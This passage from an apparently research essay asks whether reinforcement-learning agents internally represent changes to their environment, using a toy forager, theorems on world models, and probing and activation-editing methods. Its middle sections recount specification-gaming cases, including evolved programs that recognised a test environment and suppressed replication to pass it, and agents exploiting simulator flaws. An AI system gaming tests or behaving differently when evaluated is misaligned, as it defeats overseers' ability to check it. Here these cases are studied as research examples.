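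Sometimes the agent does retain evidence of the change, but mixes it with ordinary variation. Suppose the forager counts the steps since its last meal. Under Alteration B, the count tends to be higher because slips delay the forager, but it is also high whenever the food is far away. A probe could use the count to guess the slip rate a little better than chance, but a count of 30 might mean many slips or a long walk. An observer who compares attempted moves with actual positions can tell the two apart. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a related problem, in which a missile travels 51 km when the agent's model gives a maximum of 50 km. This is strictly speaking new, but small departures from nominal values are normal.

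Finally, an agent can adjust to a change without marking it as abnormal. Boult and colleagues built a CartPole agent that simulates the effect of pushing left or right and picks the better push. Its simulations use fixed values for properties such as gravity and pole length. When they changed the real gravity or pole length within reasonable limits, the agent balanced the pole just as well, although its predictions were wrong. They could measure these errors, but the agent stored nothing about them and its internal model did not change.

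A constant sideways force did hurt this agent, because it changes which push is right. Boult and colleagues point out that one could build a version that estimates such quantities from its observations. That agent's estimate of the force might move from 0 to 3, and it would adjust its pushes to match, which is parameter tracking. To mark 3 as unusual, it would also need something to compare it with, such as the old value or the range it met in training. The DEEDEE detector uses its summary of the training data. An agent's weights are also a product of its training, but that doesn't mean the agent compares its training with the present.

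### Exploiting a flaw without recognising it as one

Agents regularly find and exploit faults in simulated physics that the simulator's designers missed, which might seem to show that the agents are sensitive to anything odd about a world.

The best-known case comes from Baker and colleagues, who trained agents to play hide-and-seek. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. But after 380 million episodes, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the room to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents move without touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip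 it and move the box along with itself. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

The seekers had clearly become sensitive to what works, since they had to fetch a box, find a ramp and grip the box at the right time. That doesn't show that they represented box surfing as a flaw. A second developer who wanted a game with surfable boxes could write exactly the same physics on purpose. The two simulators would have the same interface, in the sense of Rosas and colleagues, so agents trained in them would have the same distribution of histories. If W now stands for whether the physics is a mistake or a feature, then I(W; H) = 0. By the data-processing inequality, I(W; Z) must then be 0 as well, whereas for the lamp zero was only the lowest possible value.

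Baker and colleagues could recognise surfing as a flaw because they knew how boxes behave elsewhere, but the seekers had no other physics to compare with the simulator's. For the seekers, the world would be altered if someone repaired the simulator after training so that agents could push only while on the ground.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside a neural network's learned model of the video game Doom. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the model's monsters from ever firing. The trick relied on errors in the model, so it didn't work in the real game. Dharna and colleagues describe such errors as new laws of physics for an agent trained inside the model.

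Some exploits don't involve anything that could represent a flaw. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulator for soft robots that took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies so small, and therefore time steps so large, that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The force that corrected this sent the bodies vibrating across the floor. The exploit is a body shape that selection found by trying many bodies, and a body shape doesn't represent a fault in the simulator. Reinforcement learning also tries many behaviours and strengthens those that earn reward, so an agent can exploit a flaw without noticing anything strange.

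Another story from the same collection is better evidence that a learner can tell two worlds apart. A researcher named Ofria was evolving small programs that copied themselves, and he wanted to stop them from copying faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying during the test.

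These programs did distinguish the test environment from the normal one, and they used the difference. But both environments were present throughout their evolution, and any fast program that failed to tell them apart was removed. When Ofria gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, the programs could no longer recognise it. They began performing the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. The case shows that selection can produce programs that recognise a recurring difference that matters for survival. It gives no reason to expect them to recognise a new difference, or one that doesn't matter for survival.

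### Would a sufficiently capable agent retain everything?

Perhaps the forager that ignores the lamp is just a bad agent, and a sufficiently capable one would retain everything it observed. Rosas and colleagues prove that the complete history can serve as a valid model of the world, though they compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget. If the agent state is the complete history, then I(W; Z) = I(W; H), so the state keeps all the information the history contains about W. But this reply relies on assumptions about memory, training and goals.

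Tracking the lamp alone takes little memory, since a count of up to 1,000 flashes fits in 10 bits. But a count would miss a lamp that began to flash on exactly every tenth step, because the average rate would still be 0.1. More generally, any summary that gives the same value for two different records of the lamp will miss an alteration that only makes one record more common and the other less common by the same amount. An agent therefore has to keep the whole log to be sure of catching every alteration detectable from it, but Boult and colleagues note that agents "rarely store all inputs".

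Training also has to encourage the agent to retain the information. In the hide-and-seek experiments, episodes lasted 240 steps, but the training procedure traced the effects of the recurrent memory back over only 10 steps at a time. The memory could carry information for longer, but training did not directly reinforce this. Allchin's agents barely encoded a state that their reward depended on, which shows that when the training algorithm is weak, an agent can fail to encode even a relevant variable.

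To test what their agents retained, Baker and colleagues held an agent in place while six boxes slid left or right behind a wall, then trained a classifier to read from the agent's recurrent activations how many had gone each way. The classifier did slightly worse with agents trained on hide-and-seek than with agents trained to reach rarely visited states. As hide-and-seek training went on, the agents got better at navigation tasks that need memory, but changes in box counting seemed to be temporary. The differences were small and came from three training runs, so they are weak evidence. Still, one would not expect them if agents retained more of everything as they became more capable.

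An agent's goals affect whether it has a use for the lamp's flash rate. It would have one if it might later have to answer questions about the lamp, or if it had met worlds where lamps signal danger, but a forager trained only to survive in this world has none. If we define a capable agent as one that is ready for any future goal, it would have to retain a great deal, but that is a much stronger requirement than skill at the task it was trained on. The next section covers theorems about how much a given task forces an agent to track.

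Suppose, though, that an agent does keep the complete log. A probe trained on the agent's state could then detect Alteration A as well as any outside observer, because it would have the same record from which to count the flashes. Its success would show that the log contains the evidence, which the outside observer had already established. A notebook listing every flash would pass the same test. The probe's success would not show whether the agent itself ever counts the flashes or acts on the count.

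## When does maximising reward force an agent to track a change?

A forager trained to survive has no reason to keep a complete log, which would preserve every trace of an alteration, unless the log helps it survive. We can calculate how much tracking a change would help.

### What tracking the slip rate is worth

Suppose the forager must choose between two routes to its food. The short route crosses three crumbling cells, where a single slip is fatal. The long route avoids them but passes a predator, and the forager survives this route 60% of the time whatever the slip rate.

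At the original slip rate of 0.1, the chance of surviving the short route is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the short route is better. Alteration B raises the slip rate to 0.3, which cuts that chance to 0.7³ = 0.343 and makes the long route better.

Suppose 20% of training episodes have the higher slip rate. A forager that can't distinguish the two kinds does best by always taking the short route, and survives 0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.343 = 0.652 of the time. A forager that can distinguish them takes the long route in the altered episodes and survives 0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.703 of the time. Tracking the slip rate therefore raises the survival rate by 0.051, or about five survivals per hundred episodes.

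The value depends on how common the altered episodes are:

| Share of altered episodes in training | Best route for a blind forager | Survival if blind | Survival if informed | Value of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 20% | Short | 0.652 | 0.703 | 0.051 |
| One third | Short, by a hair | 0.600 | 0.686 | 0.086 |
| 50% | Long | 0.600 | 0.665 | 0.065 |
| All | Long | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

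If no training episode is altered, a forager that ignores its slips earns exactly as much reward as one that counts them, so maximising reward does not select for counting. If someone applies Alteration B after training, the forager that ignores its slips survives only 34.3% of the time, but that happens too late to affect what it learned.

A change can also be deadly without being worth tracking. If the long route offers a survival chance of only 0.3, the short route is better at both slip rates. The alteration still more than halves the forager's chance of survival, but tracking the slip rate can't improve that chance because the best route stays the same.

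### Belief states are enough, but they are more than the agent needs

Nobody tells the forager the slip rate, so it has to infer the rate from what it has observed and done. The standard way to describe this inference is with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state of the world given that history. In this example, the only hidden variable is the slip rate.

Suppose the forager makes ten moves on safe ground before it reaches the fork. With 20% of episodes altered, the odds of alteration start at 1 to 4. Each slip then triples them, and each clean move multiplies them by 7/9:

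odds of alteration = 0.25 × 3^(slips) × (7/9)^(clean moves)

The short route is better as long as the probability of alteration is below about 33%. After zero, one or two slips in ten moves, that probability is 2%, 7% or 23%. After three slips it is 54%. The best policy is therefore to take the long route after three or more slips. An agent that follows this policy survives 67.6% of the time and gains about half of the 5.1 percentage points that perfect knowledge would add.

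A belief state is sufficient for acting well because the chance that a plan will succeed depends on the history only through what the history implies about the hidden state. An agent that remembers only its belief state can therefore do as well as one that remembers everything. But Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the classical results show only that an optimal agent can work this way, not that it must.

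Ten moves can produce 1,024 different sequences of slips and clean moves. The belief state reduces these to 11 values, one for each possible number of slips. To choose a route at the fork, the forager only needs to know whether it has slipped three or more times. A forager that keeps just that one bit survives as often as one that tracks the exact probability.

Even when tracking a change would increase reward, training may not teach an agent to do it. The best policy after ten moves survives only 2.4 percentage points more often than always taking the short route. Each episode ends in survival or death, so an experimenter comparing the two policies on separate episodes would need roughly 3,000 episodes of each to see the difference clearly. Reinforcement learning doesn't compare finished policies this way, but it learns from the same noisy outcomes, and it can fail, as it did with Allchin's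 agents.

### Which distinctions can an agent drop?

State abstraction means treating different situations as the same. It can merge situations that no agent could tell apart, and also situations that are easy to tell apart but call for the same action.

How much an agent can merge depends on what it needs to preserve. The forager can merge zero, one and two slips if it only needs to choose the best action, since the short route is best in all three cases. If it also needs to know how good that action is, it has to keep the cases separate, because the chance of surviving the short route falls from about 0.72 after no slips to about 0.64 after two.

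Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a network to estimate future reward alongside the policy. When the long route offers a survival chance of only 0.3, the slip rate never affects the best action, but it does affect how likely the forager is to survive. If some training episodes are altered, a network trained to predict survival will make smaller errors by tracking the slip rate. If the policy shares that network's activations, the slip rate could become decodable from the agent state even though no choice depends on it.

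The lamp makes no difference to either the best action or its value, so an agent can drop it completely without losing any reward.

Value equivalence applies the same idea to learned models of the world. A model is value-equivalent to the real world for a given set of plans if it predicts the expected reward each plan would earn in the real world, though it may be wrong about everything else. A value-equivalent model of the forager's world could leave out the lamp or have it flash constantly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly describes models that represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

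### Must every good regulator be a model?

One famous result seems to contradict all this. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome under control, such as a thermostat. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. The paper concludes that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment. If that were right, a forager that survives well would have to model its world, perhaps including any changes to it.

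The proof establishes much less. Conant and Ashby measured success by entropy, which is lowest when the outcome is most predictable. They showed that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, any two actions it might take in the same state of the system must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore take one fixed action in each state without raising the entropy. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby counted any such function as a model.

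Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem's proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so a regulator could qualify as a model just by copying its input to its output. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function from the system's state to the regulator's output could be constant. By this standard, a forager that takes the short route whatever happens could count as a model of its world. Outcomes can also be predictable without being good, as when a forager starves every time.

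*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that applies more widely. If an agent keeps itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, an observer can always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices and can be trivial, so the theorem doesn't imply that a surviving forager distinguishes one slip rate from another.

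Wentworth's own repair comes closer to what the forager would need. It shows that an agent must store the full belief state, in some encoding, under four conditions:

- The agent makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so the agent has to remember some of it until it decides.
- The agent stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.
- Later information can present it with many different decisions. For any two different beliefs, at least one of these decisions must have a different best answer.

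The fork with a fixed long route fails the last condition, which is why one bit was enough. Now suppose the survival chance on the long route varies between episodes, and the forager learns it only on reaching the fork. The forager should take the long route after two slips if the chance is 0.7, but after only one if it is 0.72. If the chance can take any value between 0.343 and 0.729, any two slip counts call for different choices in some episode, so the forager has to remember the exact count, which is equivalent to remembering the belief state.

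### What robust and general agents must know

More recent theorems assume an agent that does well in many situations and show what its behaviour implies. The measure of performance is regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision after observing part of its environment. The environment is a network of variables that influence one another, and researchers can intervene on any of them. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally under every such intervention, including random mixtures of them, one can reconstruct from its decisions the causal relations among all the variables that influence its reward. This holds for almost all environments in which some interventions change the best decision. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal,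 the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's regret, the shortfall in expected reward.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is told which alteration has occurred, so their theorem doesn't prove that robust agents detect alterations. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward knowing that the patients there have received a particular treatment, and needs causal knowledge to work out its consequences. Being told makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least as much causal knowledge. If it acts well in two worlds that call for different decisions, it must also have detected the difference from its observations. But the theorem assumes this good performance, and gives no reason to expect it from an agent that trained in only one world.

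The reconstruction also covers only variables that influence the reward, so it leaves out the lamp. The proof applies only when the agent's decision doesn't change the part of the world that determines its reward, so it doesn't cover the forager, whose moves determine whether it reaches food. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that claims to have done so.

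Richens, Abel and colleagues study agents that face new goals in one unchanging world. Their agent observes the state fully and can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probability P of each transition in the world, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

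The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. The forager, for example, could aim to move in a certain direction from a certain cell n times with at most k slips, or with more than k. Its first action commits it to one goal. If slips are rare, the first goal is easier unless k is very small. A researcher can estimate the slip rate by varying k and noting where the forager's choice switches. If the true slip rate is 0.1 and the agent is optimal and can handle 101 subgoals, the formula limits the estimate's error to about 0.042.

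The guarantee does not hold for an agent that optimises only for the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act optimally even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

For the forager, the important assumption is that the world's rules never change. The theorem recovers a model of the world in which the agent is competent. A forager trained at a slip rate of 0.1 might encode that value in its policy, and if the policy doesn't adjust to recent events, asking the same questions after Alteration B would still give about 0.1. The agent could compare this encoded normal value with the present, as a mismatch representation requires. But Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose. Nor do they show that the model appears in the activations the agent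 carries from step to step.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't observe the full state, and assumes the agent is competent at far fewer goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) needs only one goal. It shows that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions available in each.

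Such information can be very coarse. The fork has one state and two options, so the choice there gives a single bit. If an optimal forager takes the short route when the long one offers a survival chance of 0.6, we can conclude that the slip rate is below about 0.157, where the two routes are equally good, but we can't tell whether it is 0.05 or 0.15.

### When forgetting costs reward

Nayebi's theorems are the closest to the forager's situation, because they concern an agent that sees only part of the world and must rely on memory. They also require the agent to perform well only on average, whereas Richens and colleagues required it to perform well on every goal.

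Nayebi treats competence as a series of bets on whether a certain event will happen if the agent carries out a given sequence of actions. An agent with low average regret must usually choose the right side when the odds clearly favour one. If its memory doesn't distinguish two histories that call for opposite bets, the agent has to bet the same way after both, so it will be wrong after at least one of them.

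Suppose two long histories end with the same observation, but one makes it practically certain that the slip rate is 0.1 and the other that it is 0.3. The forager must bet on whether it would cross the three crumbling cells safely. It should bet yes after the first history, where the chance is 0.729, and no after the second, where it is 0.343. If its memory merges the two histories, its best option is to always bet yes. After the second history, it then wins with probability 0.343 instead of 0.657, a relative shortfall of 48%. Averaged over the two histories, its regret is 24%.

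Nayebi's general bound is

average regret ≥ q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

γ measures how clear the bets are. The event's probability is at least 0.5 + γ after one history and at most 0.5 − γ after the other. The variable q is the share of tests in which the agent faces such a bet on histories that its memory merges. In the example, γ is 0.157 and every test is of this kind, so q is 1 and the bound gives the same 24%.

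If only 1% of the tests depend on the slip rate, the bound falls to 0.24%, and an agent could merge the two histories and still look almost perfect. With no such tests, q is zero and the bound imposes no constraint. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

The bets also determine how precisely an agent must track something. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting on whether events will happen doesn't generally reveal what probabilities the agent assigns to them. Recovering those probabilities requires the agent to compare the same event with lotteries that have different chances of winning. The fork is a bet of this kind, where the long route is a lottery that wins 60% of the time. With K evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 1/(4K²). One lottery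 therefore allows a typical error of up to 0.5, while ten lower that limit to 0.05.

A further result covers agents that face a mixture of conditions, which Nayebi calls regimes. If two regimes call for opposite bets on the same question, an agent with low regret must remember which regime it is in whenever this matters. A forager trained on some altered episodes is in much the same position. But it only needs to remember whether the slip rate is high, so the theorem guarantees only parameter tracking.

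A forager trained only to survive doesn't place explicit bets on future events either. Its choices act as bets only when the better option depends on what will happen, so it faces far fewer tests than Nayebi's agent.

### What follows for novel alterations

None of these theorems guarantees that an agent will represent a novel alteration. If every training episode had a slip rate of 0.1, the forager's training included no tests in which the slip rate mattered. It could have earned the maximum reward without remembering its slips.

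Even an ideal reasoner can fail to detect a novel alteration. Consider a forager that updates its belief state perfectly, starting from the frequencies it met in training. It never met a slip rate of 0.3, so it gives that rate an initial probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. If it slipped ten times in a row, it would attribute this to one-in-ten-billion bad luck. To suspect a change, it would have to start by giving some probability to conditions it never met in training, and training in a single fixed world doesn't reward it for that.

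The theorems can still be useful once an alteration has happened. Suppose a forager with no altered episodes in its training switches to the long route after a series of slips, and survives nearly as often as possible at both slip rates. The theorems then imply that its memory distinguishes histories with many slips from histories with few. But a researcher would have to observe this success first, because the theorems don't predict it.

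Trained agents might also represent more than reward requires. Wentworth's proof shows that the agent's memory contains the belief state *and nothing else*, but only because it assumes a penalty for storing information. Ordinary training often imposes little or no such penalty. A recurrent network may therefore carry traces of slips or lamp flashes that never helped it earn reward, and a probe may be able to read them.

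Variety in training could help too. A forager trained on slip rates between 0 and 0.2 has a reason to estimate the slip rate from its recent moves. The theorems don't determine what that estimate would do at a rate of 0.3. It might keep rising, because the calculation doesn't have to stop at 0.2, or it might level off near 0.2, because training never penalised the network for what it would do at higher rates.

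Generalisation might even produce a mismatch representation. Suppose many different things go wrong during training, such as slippery ground, misleading sensors and food that spoils early, and the best response is always to stay close to known food. An agent could earn the maximum reward either with a separate detector for each problem or with a single signal that rises whenever events depart from the usual pattern. A network that learned the single signal might respond to a kind of alteration it had never met, while one with separate detectors might not. Both would earn the same reward in training, so only experiments on the trained agents could tell them apart.

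## How could one test whether the agent itself represents the change?

Researchers usually probe a trained forager's activations to find out what it represents. A good probe score doesn't by itself show that the agent represents the change, because the score can come from the agent's behaviour, the latest observation, the network's random wiring, or what the probe itself has learned.

### How a linear probe works

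Suppose the question is whether a trained forager's state carries information about Alteration B, which raises the slip rate from 0.1 to 0.3. A researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the forager's weights, so that the test cannot teach the forager anything.
2. Run the forager many times in each world. At each step, save the agent state z with a label, which is 1 in the altered world and 0 in the original.
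3. Divide the runs into a training set and a test set, keeping each run whole. Neighbouring steps have nearly the same agent state, so a probe that trained on step 40 of a run would have an unfair advantage on step 41. Allchin split the data this way, with 70% of episodes for training.
4. Fit the probe on the training set. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score s = w·z + b. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability that the world is altered. Training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels.
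5. Compute the AUROC of the scores on the test set.

A high AUROC on runs held out from the probe's training shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates the two worlds. The alteration can then be decoded from the activations, but the agent does not necessarily use that information.

A low AUROC is harder to interpret. The researcher may have collected too few runs, or the network may encode the change in a form that no weighted sum of activations can capture. For example, two activations might have the same sign in the altered world and opposite signs in the original. Their signs together identify the world perfectly, but neither activation is informative alone, and a weighted sum of the two doesn't separate the worlds.

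Researchers who want to follow a representation through training need new data at each stage. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate set of runs for each saved version of the agent, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

### Why the weights must stay frozen

Another way to test what a network represents is to fine-tune it, which means training the whole network a little further to predict the quantity of interest. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) shows that this can mislead. The paper tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits also encoded gravitational force. A linear probe on the frozen activations gave estimates that correlated at 0.91 with the true force under conditions outside the training range. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A researcher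 who used only fine-tuning would have concluded that the network had not learned about force.

The opposite error occurred with networks trained on simulated supernovae. These networks predicted poorly, and linear probes recovered the gas's internal energy with a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, because it taught the network the quantity the researchers were trying to measure.

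Internò and colleagues also count nonlinear probes as invasive. But in the orbit test, a small nonlinear network that read the frozen activations scored 0.88, so the damage there came from changing the weights. The fine-tuning data may also have contributed, since every example had a star of the same mass. These networks were trained to predict and were not reinforcement-learning agents. Still, the problem is worse for the forager, because fine-tuning it to report slips trains it to look for them.

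### What else a probe could be reading

Alteration B changes the forager's behaviour and circumstances, so a probe could separate the two worlds by reading hunger instead of slips.

A simulator lets the researcher control for this. The researcher pauses a run in the original world, copies the simulator and the agent state, and changes the slip rate in one copy. Both copies then carry out the same recorded list of actions, whatever the policy would have chosen. For Alteration A, this removes every difference except the lamp. For Alteration B, it removes only the differences in the forager's choices, because the extra slips still affect where the forager ends up and how hungry it gets. The researcher must therefore also compare the agent states at a moment when both copies receive the same observation, with the same position, food, energy and lamp, so that any remaining difference must come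 from memory.

Replayed actions can put the network in unusual situations, so probing the agent in ordinary runs is also worthwhile. Allchin used both kinds of data on agents trained with 153 hidden machines. The probe failed to recover the hidden state for 106 machines when the agents acted for themselves, and for 112 when the actions were random. It failed in both cases for 102 machines, so the choice of data changed the result for 14.

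A probe can also read elapsed time instead of the alteration. If the alteration always starts at step 100, every altered step comes late in its run, so a probe can identify altered steps from drift in the agent's state over time. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of their fifteen external detectors reported a change in runs where nothing had changed. Branched runs avoid the timing problem if the researcher compares the two copies at the same step.

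Where branching is impossible, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, suggests training a second probe after shuffling the labels among all states from the same position in a sequence. This control probe can learn only how common each label is at each position, so the real probe has to be more accurate than the control.

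The latest observation can also reveal which world the agent is in, without any memory. For example, the current lamp reading alone identifies the right world 60% of the time. To control for this, one can train the same kind of probe on the current observation alone and check that the probe trained on the agent's state is more accurate.

A stricter baseline gives the probe the full history of observations. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) applies this baseline to networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. A score of 0 is equivalent to always guessing the most common answer, and 1 is a perfect reading. In the standard game, a linear probe for the pieces on the board scored 0.792 from the raw list of moves and 0.975 from the trained network, so the network had made the board easier for the probe to read. In a simplified game where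 captured pieces never change colour, the probe scored 0.988 from both, so the network gave it no advantage.

### What an untrained network already remembers

Even an untrained recurrent network keeps traces of past inputs for a while. Suppose that in one such network, each flash raises a certain combination of activations by a fixed amount, and this combination then decays by 10% per step. Its value is then a count of recent flashes in which older flashes count for less. Under Alteration A, this count alone would separate the two worlds with an AUROC of about 0.94.

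Brodjian and colleagues found something similar in transformers, which have no recurrent memory but can look back over earlier inputs. They trained these networks to predict a simple scene of moving discs. When tested with a small nonlinear probe, untrained networks scored within 0.03 of trained ones in every version of the scene except the one where discs vanished for several frames, so the network had to keep track of objects missing from its input.

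As a control, one can feed the same histories to the agent's network as it was before training and probe it in the same way. If the scores match, training on reward did not improve the encoding. The agent state still contains the information, though, and the trained policy may have learned to use it.

### How powerful should the probe be?

A powerful probe can do work that the agent never did, such as counting the slips in a stored record of moves and positions.

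Linear probes reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the state stored the last 50 lamp readings separately, a linear probe could count the flashes by giving every reading the same weight.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising the words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

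A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The nonlinear probe was much better at memorising but had no meaningful advantage on the real task. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

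*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a simple lookup table solves them, which means they may have little in common with the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read an untrained model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, and selectivity is best treated as a warning sign.

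To adapt the idea to the forager, one has to assign the arbitrary labels to something that recurs across runs, such as the cells of the grid. If each run received its own arbitrary label, nothing learned from the training runs would carry over to the test runs, and every probe would score at chance. A probe that easily learns arbitrary labels for cells could also learn which cells the forager visits more often in the altered world.

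The probe should also use the same weights at every step. In the orbit test, Internò and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.91 to 0.96 by fitting a separate linear probe for each time step, but separate probes can fit a relationship that the network does not represent in a simple form.

### Does the agent use what the probe finds?

A probe that passes all these checks shows that the agent's state contains information about the change. To test whether the agent uses that information, a researcher has to alter it and see whether the agent acts differently.

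One approach is removal. The probe's weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and a researcher can erase the component of the state along it:

z′ = z − w(w·z) / ‖w‖²

Other directions may carry the same information, so *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trains a new probe after each removal, erases its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. In BERT, a language model, a probe could find where phrases start with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. After that information was erased, BERT still predicted words with 94% accuracy. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as it is during training, erasing the information lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

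Erasing parts of speech lowered the accuracy from 94% to 62%. To check that this was not just general damage, Elazar and colleagues erased the same number of random directions, which lowered it only to 90%. This control matters even more when many dimensions are removed. Erasing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions and reduced the accuracy to 7%, but erasing 738 random dimensions reduced it to 12%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

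In a recurrent agent, erasing an estimate once may not be enough. If the researcher erases the forager's estimate of the slip rate at step 50, the forager can rebuild it from the next few slips, so the researcher has to keep erasing it until the forager makes the decision of interest.

A second approach is to edit the information and check that the agent's action changes *as predicted*. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this with an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. They raised a probe's reading to a chosen value α with the smallest possible change to the activations:

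z′ = z + w × max(0, α − w·z) / ‖w‖²

Their probe for the direction in which each box would move had an F1 score of 86 out of 100, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Editing the agent's activations along the directions this probe had learned changed the agent's action as intended in about 49% of cases. A probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 of 74, but the edits worked in only about 5% of cases. Both kinds of information could be decoded, but the evidence that the agent used the first was much stronger.

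A large enough edit disrupts any network, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that high values of α made the agent act at random. The effect of an edit therefore needs to be compared with controls. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares its edits with no change, random edits and edits towards the wrong target. It also requires the edit to produce the intended sequence of later events, not only a new probe reading.

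It also helps to try the method on an agent that is likely to use the information. Allchin trained seven agents with an extra objective that taught them to predict the hidden state. Editing that state changed their preferred action as predicted in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random edits of the same size.

If editing a variable in a network's activations doesn't change its output, the network may still represent that variable, because the direction a probe reads may not be the one the network uses. Brodjian and colleagues edited a disc's position so that a linear probe read exactly the new position, but the network's prediction of the next frame hardly changed. They then trained a separate network to produce a complete set of activations from the discs' positions and speeds. When they wrote these activations into the model, its prediction changed as intended. They still concluded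 that the activations probably contained a rough picture of the next frame, with no separate record of where the discs were.

Transplanting the agent's whole hidden state avoids having to guess the right direction. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) copied the hidden state of an agent that had already adapted to its task into the start of a new episode. The typical time to adapt fell from about 250 steps to 50, but returned to about 250 when the dimensions singled out by the paper's analysis were randomised. For the forager, a researcher could copy the hidden state from a slippery run into a normal one. This would also transfer any memory of hunger or food, so the researcher should then narrow the transplant to the component that represents the slip rate.

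One can also test whether the agent uses its history without looking at its activations. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, gives an agent two different histories followed by the same observation, then adds up the absolute differences between its action probabilities, for a total between 0 and 2. If a forager choosing between two routes takes the short one with probability 0.95 after a history without slips and 0.10 after one with many, the total is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7. The forager's choice therefore depends on something in its history, but not necessarily the slip rate.

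Galozy also found that training can weaken such a dependence, and that this weakening can go unnoticed. Ten agents learned to remember which of two signals they had seen at the start of an episode, and reached a distance above 1.9. Galozy then continued their training with one signal appearing in 98% of episodes. The average distance fell to about 1.4, while reward in episodes with the common signal stayed close to the maximum.

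### Telling a mismatch from a slip estimate

A signal that passes every test so far could still be an ordinary estimate of the slip rate. To count as a mismatch representation, it must respond to any kind of departure from what the agent learned.

The natural test is to train a probe on some kinds of alteration and test it on another. For example, a researcher could train it on extra slips, food that spoils early and position readings that are off by one cell, then test it on the lamp. If each alteration leaves a separate trace, the AUROC on the lamp should be about 0.5. The lamp is a good test because it is harmless, while all three training alterations make the forager hungrier. A probe trained on them might detect hunger rather than the alteration, and then appear to succeed on any other harmful alteration.

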